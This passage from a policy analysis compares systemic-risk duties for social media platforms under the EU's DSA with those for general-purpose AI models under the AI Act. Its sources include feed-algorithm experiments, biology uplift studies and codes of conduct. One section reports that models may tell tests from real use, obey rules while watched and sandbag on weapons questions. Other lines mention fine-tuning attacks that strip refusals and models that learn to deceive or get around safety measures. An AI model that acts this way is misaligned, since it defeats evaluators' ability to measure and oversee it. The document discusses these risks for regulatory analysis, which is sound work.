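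The Knight-Georgetown Institute wants platforms to summarize these experiments in their assessments and state the goals of the teams that design the product. The first published assessments contained few figures. TikTok's assessment described a tool that lets minors and their parents set a daily time limit, but neither the assessment nor the audit addressed whether the tool works. Documents from US lawsuits show that TikTok's own teams expected time management tools to do little about harmful use.

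### The 2020 election experiments

Harm to political life is harder to measure than lost sleep. In the best-known attempt, academics cooperated with Meta to run experiments on its platforms Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US presidential election.

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that replaced users' usual Facebook and Instagram feeds with one that showed the newest posts first. These users spent much less time on the platforms. The amount of political and untrustworthy content they saw rose on both, while the amount of uncivil content fell on Facebook. Their political knowledge and attitudes did not change significantly over three months.

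In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) tested whether seeing mostly posts from their own side makes people more extreme. The experiment involved 23,377 Facebook users and ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. A randomly chosen group was shown fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics. These posts made up 36.2% of what the group saw, compared with 53.7% for the other participants.

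None of the eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. The team could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. An effect of 0.12 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

Critics later questioned whether the 2020 experiments had tested Facebook's usual algorithm. According to University College Dublin, Bagchi, Grabowicz and their co-authors point out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to the news feed from around the start of November 2020 to make untrustworthy news less visible. For part of the study, the "normal" algorithm therefore suppressed such news more than usual, so comparisons with it can't show what the algorithm does in an ordinary month.

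### Turning the algorithm on

A more recent experiment suggests another reason why the 2020 studies found so little. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports on 4,965 active X users in the United States, studied for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, so the researchers could pay people to use one or the other without the company's help. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed beforehand.

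Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, as in 2020, but switching it on did. Among people who had started with the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not switch. A combined index of views on policy and current affairs moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Neither switch significantly affected party loyalty or affective polarisation (hostility towards supporters of the other party).

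Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that people kept following them after the algorithm was removed. An experiment that only removes an algorithm would miss such an effect because the change has already happened. The size of the effect is also right at the limit of what Nyhan and colleagues could rule out, although the two teams measured different attitudes.

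The result has its own limits. People who had chosen the chronological feed were a minority and may respond to an algorithm differently from other users. The experiment also covered one platform in one country, while a DSA assessment must address risks in the EU.

Other researchers have changed the ranking of particular kinds of post instead of the whole feed. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to move hostile and antidemocratic posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 X users for ten days during the 2024 US campaign. This did affect how people felt about the other party. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five redesigned feeds on 9,386 people and found significant changes in three of its ten main outcomes, including polarisation. These experiments suggest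 that a platform can reduce hostility by changing its feed, which matters for the DSA's duty to mitigate risk, but they are weaker evidence that the existing feed caused the hostility.

### Why the cause stays in dispute

*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) describes a basic problem with all such trials. Drug trials rely on one patient's pill having no effect on another patient, but users of a social network affect one another. If half of a group of friends get a calmer feed and post less angrily, the other half see calmer posts too, and the difference between the halves shrinks. A small trial can also miss what would happen if everyone's feed changed, because politicians and activists would still be writing for the old algorithm during the trial.

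The same paper points out that the algorithm may have shaped whom people follow years before a trial begins. Showing them fewer posts from those accounts for a few weeks doesn't undo that. The X experiment supports this objection.

A perfect experiment could show that a feed makes people more conservative or more left-wing, but deciding whether either shift is a "negative effect" on civic discourse under Article 34 would still require a value judgment.

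The DSA requires a platform to assess "foreseeable" effects as well as actual ones, so the platform doesn't have to wait for proof. But the Commission has to defend a fine in court. Some scholars at the workshop that Jóźwiak summarised thought fines over systemic risks would be hard to substantiate with the data available in 2025.

### What data access has added so far

Article 40 of the DSA is supposed to improve those data. It lets researchers who study systemic risks get information from very large platforms. Article 40(12) covers data that anyone can see, such as public posts. Article 40(4) covers internal data, which could include the results of A/B tests, but a national authority must first vet the researchers and their project.

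The Commission has already enforced the rule on public data. According to Tech Policy Press' *What the X fine reveals about data access under Article 40*, €40 million of its fine against X was for breaking this rule. The decision also confirmed that researchers don't have to pay for access, belong to an institution or live in the EU.

Internal data has proved much harder to get. Researchers have been able to apply for it since October 2025 (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). The national authorities had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026 (European Commission, 2026, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*). By mid-September they hadn't approved any, according to notes on a talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS (Bruns, 2026, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

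In DSA Observatory's *If at first you don’t succeed* (2026), one group of researchers describes its failed application for data from TikTok. The Irish authority, which handled the request because TikTok has its EU base in Ireland, took about 80 working days to refuse it. The application failed on five of seven conditions. Among other things, the researchers hadn't sufficiently justified the data they wanted or the period it should cover.

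That condition is hard to meet for anyone who hasn't worked at the company. Bruns notes that researchers have to guess what internal data a platform might hold, and that the catalogues meant to tell them are still superficial. The two X experiments avoided this problem, one by using a public setting and the other by using software that reordered the feed. As of September 2026, no internal data obtained under Article 40(4) had yet informed the debate about what feeds do.

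### Testing what a model can do

AI companies usually begin with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that testers can score. One of them, the Virology Capabilities Test, asks for help with practical laboratory problems. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that the leading model in 2025 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on this test, even within their own specialities.

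Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but most test short tasks with clear answers, so companies also test models in simulated settings. To test for cyber offence, for example, they can build a copy of a company's network with hidden flaws and let the model try to take control of it. This shows whether the model can complete a long series of steps and recover from its mistakes. The copy may still be easier to attack than a real network, where somebody might notice the intruder and shut it out.

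Neither method measures how much a model helps a person. Researchers measure this with "uplift" studies, which work much like drug trials. They give one group access to AI models and another only the internet, then compare how well the two groups perform the same task.

### Two uplift studies, two answers

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Both groups could use websites and videos, but only one could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how to do the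 tasks or told them which materials to use.

Three of the tasks were central to the process: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference far too small to be meaningful. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it), and they generally got further through the steps of each task.

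With so few successes, the trial couldn't rule out a real effect. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62 times. A regulator couldn't tell from this result whether AI added no danger or a considerable amount.

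Zhang and colleagues got a much more alarming result for work done at a computer. Their 57 novices answered difficult biology questions and did longer design and programming tasks, some with a limit of 13 hours. With AI, they were 4.16 times as accurate as with the internet alone. They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks that allowed a comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

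The two results are compatible. Knowing what to do is only part of laboratory work, and the participants in the first trial also had to keep cells alive and handle unfamiliar equipment. The models also made mistakes, often suggesting the wrong DNA sequences or chemicals. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The laboratory trial is therefore the better guide to what a beginner could have done in 2025, and the computer study shows why that could change. Both studies used models far weaker than those of late 2026, so a company can't cite the 5.2% figure as evidence that its newest model is safe.

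### How model tests can mislead

A test can miss some of a model's capabilities if testers phrase a task badly, allow too little time or leave out a tool that a determined attacker would add. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices weren't drawing on everything the models could do. A model that looks harmless when a beginner uses it can therefore look dangerous when the user has more practice.

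A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. If it has learned that testers penalise dangerous behaviour, it might follow the rules during tests and break them in real use, or deliberately do badly on questions about weapons. The International AI Safety Report 2026 noted that models had become more likely to tell tests from real use. The AI code requires signatories to test in ways that minimise both problems, but a good result alone can't show that they have succeeded, because a safe model and one hiding its abilities may give the same answers.

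Observing models more closely and for longer could help. In November 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations", in which outside evaluators would work inside an AI company with access similar to an employee's. They might see incident records and logs of how the company itself uses its models. These would add evidence of how models behave in ordinary work, which is closer to the evidence platforms have about their users. The workshop is due in January 2027, and the AI Office was still asking how much access to give evaluators and for how long.

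Even a flawless test measures only ability, which is one part of the probability of harm. Suppose that two groups per decade would seriously attempt a biological attack, each with a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.02. If a model makes success 1.4 times as likely, that number rises to 0.028. If the model also leads eight more groups to try by making an attack look feasible, it rises to 0.14, seven times the original figure. An uplift study can estimate the 1.4 but cannot measure how many groups will try.

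### A risk score and a risk tier

Article 34 of the DSA requires platforms to consider the severity and probability of each risk, and they commonly score both. Suppose a video platform scores compulsive use by teenagers 4 out of 5 for severity and 3 out of 5 for probability, then multiplies the two to get 12 out of 25. After introducing a bedtime reminder, it lowers the probability to 2 and reports a remaining risk of 8, which it calls moderate.

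An A/B test could prove this wrong by showing that teenagers with the reminder stay on the app just as late as those without it. The platform would then have had no reason to lower the likelihood score. A survey could also prove it wrong, but only if the platform had defined a score of 2, for instance as fewer than 5% of its teenage users developing the problem in a year. If a 2 just means "unlikely", the platform can keep its score even after a survey finds the problem in 12% of its teenage users.

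Multiplying severity by likelihood can also hide differences between risks. A nuisance that is certain to happen (severity 1, likelihood 5) and a very unlikely catastrophe (severity 5, likelihood 1) both score 5, though few people would treat them alike.

The AI code's capability tiers work differently. Suppose a company puts a model in its top tier for cyber offence if the model can break into a well-defended test network without human help. The company will release a model only if it stays below that tier with a safety margin, which the company takes to mean that the model fails in all of 50 attempts. A new model fails all 50, so the company releases it.

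If an outside tester then gets the model to break into the same network even once, the company has put it in the wrong tier. Fifty failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because a model with a 1% chance of success at each independent attempt would fail all 50 about 60% of the time. An attacker who let it try 500 times would almost certainly get in.

So the tier is easier to disprove than a vaguely defined score. The acceptance criterion is harder to disprove, because it rests on the company's judgement that models below the top tier are safe enough to release. A disastrous attack with such a model would be strong evidence against that judgement, but it would come too late to prevent the harm. A few years without such an attack wouldn't prove the company right, since perhaps nobody capable had tried.

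### Is model risk more testable or more speculative?

People who think frontier models are easier to test than platforms can point to the break-in experiment. Before release, the company can repeat it on the same model, change one condition at a time and let somebody else check the result, but nobody can rerun an election with different feeds to test a platform. A platform also has millions of users who influence one another, while a test network does what its builders designed it to do.

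Critics argue that precise measurements of a model's ability can make a guess about harm look more scientific than it is. There is no record of AI-assisted pandemics, so past cases can't be used to estimate how often one will happen. Hacker and colleagues cite scholars, including Kutterer, who see the AI Act's use of "systemic risk" as more about precaution under uncertainty than about identified threats to a clearly defined system. Harm from platforms, by contrast, has identifiable victims, such as the people whose photographs were edited with Grok to make them appear undressed.

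Which side is right depends on the risk. Cyber offence is highly testable, and the danger has not been speculative since the summer of 2026, when models under test broke into other organisations' systems. For biological weapons, the sceptics are right that nobody can reliably quantify the danger, but that is a poor reason to do without safeguards, because the missing evidence would have to come from an attack.

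Harmful manipulation is hard to assess in chatbots for the same reason it is in social media feeds. A chatbot's effect on an election depends on how millions of people use it and talk to one another afterwards. To find out how ChatGPT affects public debate in Europe, OpenAI will need evidence from its users as well as tests of its models.

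## Can a model's maker assess risks that arise in other companies' products?

OpenAI can study how people use ChatGPT because it runs ChatGPT. When another company builds one of OpenAI's models into its own product, OpenAI sees at most the requests that the product sends to the model. A maker that publishes a model's weights doesn't even see those requests. Platforms mostly avoid this problem because the posts, the feed and the audience are all on a service they run.

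The AI Act requires the maker of a model with systemic risk to assess the risks that stem from the model's use, including in products sold by other companies. Meyers and colleagues describe the argument that led lawmakers to regulate models separately. Companies that build AI products said they couldn't be responsible for flaws in a model they had bought, and model makers replied that they couldn't be responsible for dangers that became real only in someone else's product. Lawmakers gave duties to both to keep them from blaming each other.

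### One model, three routes

Suppose a company trains a model above the AI Act's compute threshold, then uses it in its own chatbot, sells access to a firm whose software ranks job applicants, and publishes the weights for anyone to download. Under the European Commission's guidelines (2025), each of these counts as placing the model on the market, so the company is the model's provider in all three cases, although its practical control differs a great deal between them.

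| The maker can | Own chatbot | Paid access for a hiring tool | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Conversations, complaints and account histories | The tool's requests and the model's answers, as far as the contract allows | Download figures, public forums and modified copies that people share |
| Forbid | Any use, by refusing requests or closing accounts | Uses banned in the contract, by filtering requests or cutting off the customer | Uses banned in the licence, if it can find the offender and go to court |
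| Correct | The model, the filters and the interface | The model and its filters, but not how the tool uses the answers | Future versions only, because old copies keep working |

A request from the hiring tool might show the maker only a CV and an instruction to score it from 1 to 10. The maker doesn't see that the tool discards everyone who scores below 7, or that few of the people employers then invite to interview are women. A score of 6 could lose somebody a job in this product but be harmless in another.

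Meyers and colleagues note that one product can switch between several models depending on the question, in which case no single maker sees everything the user asked. They also point to the cloud companies that host many models. These companies could be important for spotting risks, but the AI Act barely deals with them.

### What the companies must tell each other

Article 53 entitles the hiring firm to documentation on what the model can and can't do, though the text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page lets the maker protect its trade secrets. The minimum contents, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12* page, include the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can be built into and the maker's rules on acceptable use. The hiring firm might learn from this that the maker never meant the model to rank people.

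Documentation describes the model as its maker knows it. If something goes wrong later, the maker and the companies that use its model may not learn of it from each other. Once the rules on high-risk systems apply to hiring tools in December 2027, an employer that discovers a serious incident will have to tell the tool's supplier and the national authority. But Meyers and colleagues find no duty on the employer or the supplier to tell the model's maker, even if the fault lies in the model and affects other products. The maker must report serious incidents to the authorities but not to its customers.

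The high-risk rules will also require the maker and the hiring firm to agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the maker will provide. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. In theory, a maker that has published its model's weights will therefore need a written agreement even with a hiring firm it may not know about.

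Meyers and colleagues want the industry to set up a shared system for reporting incidents, with a standard format and protection for trade secrets. A hiring firm that found a fault could then warn the others. Their proposal would matter most for models without systemic risk, whose makers have no duty to monitor them after release or to report serious incidents, including deaths.

### The right to complain

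If the hiring firm thinks the maker has broken the rules, it can complain to the Commission under Article 89. The complaint must describe the facts, name the provisions and give the firm's reasons (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 89*). The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) covers Articles 53 to 55, so the firm can complain about a poor assessment of systemic risk as well as missing documentation.

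The firm may find it hard to prove that the maker assessed the risks poorly. The maker sends its full Model Report to the AI Office, so the firm would often have to infer from the model's behaviour what the maker failed to test. The firm must also identify itself when it complains. The Commission promises confidentiality, but a firm that depends on one supplier may still hesitate, especially if the details of the complaint would reveal its identity.

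People who suffer the harm can't use this channel. A rejected applicant might try the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, which is open to everyone, but it excludes complaints about Articles 53 to 55. The Commission therefore relies on companies that make money from a faulty model to report it through this channel.

### Monitoring after release

The AI code requires signatories to keep gathering information after release so that they notice if a risk becomes unacceptable. Measure 3.5, in the text by Samwald and colleagues, is strictest about the maker's own products. A signatory that runs a chatbot on its model must monitor the model there. For other companies' products, the signatory must consider a list of methods, but no particular one is compulsory. The methods include feedback from users, anonymous reporting channels, searches of public forums and known malware, and logs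 designed to protect privacy.

Under these rules, a maker could know a lot about how people use its own chatbot but little about how they use its model in other companies' products. If most people use the chatbot for homework and emails, its logs will contain almost no information about recruitment. The code partly corrects for this by requiring the maker to consider the software it can reasonably foresee others building around the model. The Model Report must also explain the maker's assumptions about how people will use the model. Ranking job applicants is an obvious use, so a maker that ignored it would have little excuse. The code doesn't specify how much of its customers' traffic a maker should log, but the AI Office can ask companies what they do. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office began sending formal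 requests in August 2026.

Samwald and colleagues suggest that a maker first withhold the weights and offer access only to vetted users, then widen access as monitoring results come in, because the maker can't recall weights once they are published. Withdrawing the model later only stops new downloads from the maker's own page.

A maker can also ban dangerous uses in the licence. For a model without systemic risk, the maker would then lose its exemption from some documentation duties, because the European Commission does not accept a licence as free and open-source if it restricts what people may do with the model. Makers of models with systemic risk don't get the exemption anyway, so they lose nothing under these rules by adding a ban. However, a ban does little to stop somebody who uses the model in secret.

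### When does a company that modifies a model become its provider?

The hiring firm may train the model further on its own data, which can change how the model behaves. The European Commission says the firm becomes the provider of the modified model only if this training significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's rough test is whether the extra training took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

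To meet the test by modifying Llama 3.1 405B, the firm would have to train the whole model on more than 5.2 trillion further tokens, a third of the number Meta used. Training it on 100 million tokens of old applications and hiring decisions would take about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently meet the test and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

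A firm that does pass the test with a model in the top category takes on the systemic-risk duties and has to notify the Commission. The Commission's reason is that the original maker can't reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect the risk. For changes below the threshold, the guidelines don't say who is responsible. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, concludes that responsibility implicitly stays with the original maker, even for changes made by others, unless the other company markets the modified model under its own name.

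The test relies on computing power, which is a poor guide to how dangerous a modification is. Removing a model's refusals takes far less than a third of the original compute. Samwald and colleagues say a model's safeguards must withstand this kind of "fine-tuning attack". Since the maker knows about such attacks, it can't plausibly call them unforeseeable, and before publishing the weights it should assume that somebody will remove the safeguards.

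Oddly, the rule can also make the hiring firm a provider sooner if the maker keeps its training compute secret. If the firm can't find out or estimate the figure for a model with systemic risk, its threshold becomes a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For a model that actually took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a firm that knew this could use up to 10^26, thirty times as much.

A firm can even become the provider of a model it hasn't changed. Under the guidelines, this happens when the model's maker supplies it only outside the EU and clearly rules out its use in the EU, but the firm builds it into a product for the EU market anyway. A small recruitment company could then have to carry out a full systemic-risk assessment of a model whose training data it has never seen.

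### Is the danger in the model or in the product?

Critics cited by Hacker and colleagues object that the AI Act assesses systemic risk in the model, while many harms arise in the application. Hugging Face made a similar argument in its comments on the first draft of the AI code. In its view, the choice of training data and of where to use a model typically matters much more than a slightly better test score. One of its examples was a model that seems able to summarise a person's history well enough for an office to decide on unemployment benefits. A test could measure the quality of the summaries, but not whether the office lets a clerk correct a wrong one or how long an appeal takes.

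Hugging Face concluded that developers should mainly supply information, so that independent researchers can study the risks and downstream companies can test models in context.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) reply in *Catastrophic Liability* that the most capable models can be dangerous whatever their intended use. (One of the four authors works at Hugging Face.) They too use the example of a system that evaluates job candidates. The system is high-risk because of its effect on applicants, but the model beneath it may have learned during training to deceive people or get around safety measures. The hiring firm would have no reason to look for that, and would be even less likely to check whether its recruitment software could help somebody attack a power station. If the model's maker doesn't test for such abilities, probably no company will.

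Hacker and colleagues point out that a biased model can spread the same error through hiring, lending and content moderation at once. This weakens what looks like the critics' best case, discrimination, where an employer can compare the applicants it accepts and rejects. Suppose five employers use tools that each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If the errors are independent, all five reject only one qualified applicant in 100,000. If the tools share a model and make identical errors, all five reject one in ten, though each employer still sees a 10% error rate.

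The critics are right that testing the model alone can't measure this harm, but testing each product separately would miss it too. The maker knows which products use its model but doesn't see the hiring decisions, and each firm sees only the decisions made with its own tool. Better tests by the maker are the obvious remedy for weapons and hacking risks, but for discrimination it would probably help more if the maker and its customers shared what they know.

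### How closely should makers watch their customers?

If the maker reads the hiring tool's requests, it reads the CVs of people who have never dealt with the maker. It may also see how the firm weighs experience against education. That could be the firm's most valuable secret, and the maker might sell a competing product. Samwald and colleagues list privacy-preserving logging as one possible method and call for agreements under which companies share information while protecting sensitive data. They leave the companies to decide how to balance the two.

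Even a good automatic filter exposes many innocent people's conversations to review. Suppose one conversation in a million is a serious attempt to get help with a weapon, and a filter catches 99% of these but flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. In 100 million conversations, it would catch 99 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag about 100,000 others. Employees who read everything it flagged would read about a thousand harmless conversations for each dangerous one. That could be justified for biological weapons, where one successful attack might kill thousands of people, but it would be much harder to justify for minor breaches of the maker's rules.

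Detecting discrimination requires less intrusive data. A single score rarely shows bias, so reading individual requests reveals little. If the hiring tool recommends 20% of the men and 12% of the women, the firm can report those two figures without sharing any CVs. The figures wouldn't prove that the model was at fault, but similar gaps at ten unrelated firms using the same model would be a good reason to investigate it. Firms may not want to give a supplier evidence that they could be breaking equality law, which is an argument for sending the figures to the AI Office instead.

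Closer monitoring also gives people with bad intentions a reason to switch to a downloaded model that nobody monitors. It therefore protects the public most while the best downloadable models are clearly weaker than those that companies keep on their own servers. The AI code applies similar reasoning to theft, and exempts signatories from its security commitment for any model that is less capable than one anybody can already download.

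## How binding are the codes, and what happens when a company refuses?

Many of the deadlines, risk tiers and monitoring methods in the AI code are not in the AI Act, and they apply only to companies that have signed. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Since 2023, platforms have been withdrawing from all or part of a similar code on disinformation.

A company that refuses a code must still obey the law behind it, but has to show in a different way that it has done enough to comply.

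### Who writes the codes and who judges them

Article 45 of the DSA and Article 56 of the AI Act begin almost identically, requiring officials to "encourage and facilitate" voluntary codes but not to write them.

Companies draft the codes for platforms, though Griffin (2024), in *Codes of Conduct in the Digital Services Act*, notes that the Commission may influence the content. Before the companies negotiated the 2022 disinformation code, for example, the Commission published guidance on what it wanted included, and everyone involved understood that it wouldn't accept much less. If a serious risk affects several very large platforms, the Commission can also invite them to draw up a code on that risk.

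AI companies had less control over the drafting. According to Soder and Prović, the AI Office gave the job to 13 independent experts, who worked for eleven months and took comments from more than 1,000 participants. The companies could lobby the experts but couldn't remove sentences they disliked.

The Commission assesses the finished codes under both laws. For platform codes, it does this with the European Board for Digital Services, which represents the national regulators. The AI Act had a similar arrangement with its own board of member-state representatives until July 2026. Now the Commission makes the assessment itself and only has to take "utmost account" of the board's opinion, according to the amended text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56* page.

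Böswald (2025), in *Soft Law, Hard Risks?*, objects that the Commission helps create the platform codes, evaluates them and enforces the law they belong to, while no independent body reviews its work. The 2026 amendment strengthens that objection for the AI code.

| | DSA codes of conduct | AI Act codes of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Companies, with others taking part | Independent experts, for the 2025 code |
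| Assessment | Commission and board together | Commission, after hearing the board |
| Performance indicators | Required (Art. 45(3)) | "As appropriate" (Art. 56(4)) |
| Effect of signing | May count as a suitable way to reduce a risk (Recital 104) | Company may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance (Art. 55(2)) |
| Effect of refusing | An unexplained refusal may count against the platform (Recital 104) | Company must show other adequate means (Art. 55(2)) |
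| Check on promises | Yearly independent audit (Art. 37) | Regular reports to the AI Office (Art. 56(5)) |
| If companies produce no adequate code | Commission can issue guidelines (Art. 35(3)) | Commission can adopt common rules (Art. 56(9)) |

The last row mattered while the experts were drafting the AI code, because if the companies had blocked the code, the Commission could have written rules for all of them.

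### A code is not a standard

Signing the AI code doesn't give a company the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. No such standard exists yet for Article 55.

Under Article 55(2), as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, a provider that has, for example, tested whether its model can help with cyberattacks has three ways to show that it complies.

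- If it followed a harmonised standard for such tests, the law presumes that it has met its duty, as far as the standard covers it. The Commission would have to show why the tests were still not enough.
- If it followed the AI code, it can point to its Model Report as evidence. The Commission could accept that the company kept its promises and still find that the testing fell short of Article 55.
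- If it followed neither, it must first persuade the Commission that its own method is adequate.

In practice, a signatory may be safer than this suggests, because the Commission would find it awkward to punish a company for following a code it had approved of. But signatories to the AI code set their own risk tiers and acceptance criteria, so a company and the AI Office can easily disagree about whether the company has followed the code. Signatories can also rely on the code only until a harmonised standard appears.

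The DSA has no equivalent of the first route. Its Article 44 encourages technical standards, but Böswald notes that adopting one gives a platform no presumption of compliance. Under Recital 104, the Commission may accept a platform's adherence to a code as an appropriate measure against a risk, but "the mere fact of participating" doesn't create that presumption either.

### The power the Commission gave up

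When Meta refused, the Commission could still give the AI code "general validity". The July 2026 amendment removed that power. General validity probably would not have forced Meta to do anything, although Böswald wrote in November 2025 that it might make the code binding. In EU data protection law, general validity extends a code's recognition to the whole EU but leaves companies free not to join. Nothing in the AI Act showed whether the term had a stronger meaning there.

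The amendment removed the procedure for approving a code, but Article 55(2) still refers to providers that do not adhere to an "approved" code. The term probably now means a code the Commission has assessed as adequate, since providers may rely on such a code according to Recital 41 of the European Union's amending regulation. (The recital cites Article 54(2), on companies' representatives in the EU, but evidently means Article 55(2).) A company that had refused to sign would gain nothing by arguing that no approved code exists, because it would still have to show adequate means of its own. If the argument succeeded, signatories would have to do the same.

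### What refusal costs on paper

Recital 104 of the DSA contains the nearest thing to a penalty for refusing a platform code. If a platform refuses "without proper explanations" when the Commission invites it to take part, the Commission may consider the refusal when deciding whether the platform has broken the law.

That threat is weak because it depends on an invitation, and a platform can avoid it by giving a decent explanation. Even an unexplained refusal only "could" count, "where relevant", and a recital doesn't bind on its own. It is unclear whether the recital covers a platform that joins a code but leaves out the measures it dislikes, since that platform is taking part.

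Griffin nevertheless concluded in 2024 that very large platforms could hardly avoid joining a code. The duty to reduce systemic risk is so vague that the Commission has wide discretion in enforcing it, and following a code is the simplest way for a platform to defend itself. A platform that the Commission finds in breach may also end up joining a code, because Article 75 allows it to offer to do so as part of its plan to remedy the breach.

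This pressure also worries Griffin, because companies negotiate a text in private under the Commission's supervision, and that text affects what millions of people may post, including lawful speech. A parliament would normally debate such rules in public. The problem is less serious for the parts of the AI code on weapons and cyberattacks, since hardly anyone defends that conduct, but it is more serious for the part on harmful manipulation.

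The AI Act puts the burden on companies that refuse to join a code more clearly than the Digital Services Act does, because a binding article requires them to show other adequate means of compliance. The Commission doesn't have to invite the company to join first or judge its reasons for refusing.

However, refusing to sign gives a provider more freedom. A signatory has promised to report some incidents within two days and to update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. A provider that hasn't signed must report serious incidents "without undue delay", which leaves room for argument about whether a week is too long.

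### Why signing can increase a platform's legal risk

Under Article 37 of the DSA, the yearly audit covers a platform's commitments under codes of conduct as well as its legal duties. Suppose one platform makes 40 commitments and keeps 35, while its competitor makes 20 and keeps them all. The first platform may have done more about disinformation, but its auditor would still report five failures.

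A platform can therefore do better in an audit by promising less. Böswald warns that a platform could drop its most difficult commitments, pass an audit of the rest and present the result as proof of good conduct. Böswald thinks auditors should consider how much a platform has committed to do. That would help, but auditors would need some basis for deciding which commitments a platform should have made, and the code leaves that choice to the platform.

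Unlike the Digital Services Act, the AI Act does not require independent audits of whether companies keep the commitments they make under a code, so a provider that signs the AI code is less likely to face a published finding that it broke one.

When the Commission sets a fine under the AI Act, Article 101 also requires it to take code commitments into account. The DSA's article on fines has no matching provision. Article 101 doesn't specify whether commitments should raise or lower the fine. The natural reading is that a company's fine should be lower if it signed and made an honest effort, but the Commission could also treat a broken promise as a reason to raise it. Either way, the fine is for breaking the Act, since neither law allows the Commission to fine a company merely for breaking a code.

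### The disinformation code joins the DSA

The EU's code on disinformation dates from 2018. Most false stories are lawful, and politicians were reluctant to ban them, so the Commission encouraged platforms to make voluntary promises. In 2022, companies agreed to a much stronger version with 44 commitments and 128 specific measures, including promises to work with fact-checkers, label political advertising and give researchers data. Signatories could choose among the measures, partly because some didn't suit every service.

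The 2022 code stated that it was meant to become a code of conduct under the DSA. In January 2025, signatories including Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok submitted the documents to convert it, EUbusiness reports. On 13 February the Commission and the board concluded that it met the conditions of Article 45. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, they also asked the signatories to put the code's "Structural Indicators" into practice and to further develop its rapid response system, which deals with urgent threats around elections. The code was the second to be brought under the DSA this way, after the one on illegal hate speech, according to LexBlog.

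The disinformation code's conversion into a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act took effect on 1 July 2025. Until then, platforms had mostly reported on themselves. From that date, independent auditors had to check whether they were keeping their commitments. The Commission could also use the code as a benchmark for whether a platform was doing enough about disinformation.

According to EUbusiness, "full adherence" to the code may count as an appropriate measure against risk. A platform that has dropped part of the code therefore has a weaker claim to have taken such a measure, although nobody has settled how much weaker.

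### Twitter leaves

In May 2023, EU officials announced that Twitter, now X, was leaving the disinformation code. Elon Musk had bought the company the previous autumn and dismissed most of its legal and policy staff. Twitter didn't publicly explain at the time why it was leaving.

Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the Commission, accepted that the code was voluntary but warned that the company's compliance with EU law would now be "scrutinised vigorously and urgently". Griffin took this as a sign that the Commission was prepared to treat refusal to follow a voluntary code as a breach of the DSA.

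In December 2023 the Commission opened proceedings against X that cover, among other things, whether its measures against manipulated information work. The law allows X to use its own measures in place of the disinformation code, and one of them is Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts. Two years later the Commission fined X for other breaches, including one over researchers' access to public data, but left the question about manipulated information open.

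The Commission has paid closer attention to X since it left the code, but has not penalised it separately for leaving. It is hard to tell whether the exit caused this attention, because X had given the Commission plenty of other reasons to investigate it.

### Google and others drop commitments

Google withdrew from the code's fact-checking commitments before the code became part of the DSA, but remained a signatory. In January 2025 Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, told the Commission that building fact-checks into search results and YouTube was neither appropriate nor effective for its services.

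Microsoft also withdrew from fact-checking commitments. Böswald cites a count by Democracy Reporting International, a group that promotes democratic participation, of the measures platforms had signed up to. The total fell by 31% between 2022 and early 2025. Measures to support fact-checkers fell by 64%, and those on political advertising and help for researchers also fell considerably.

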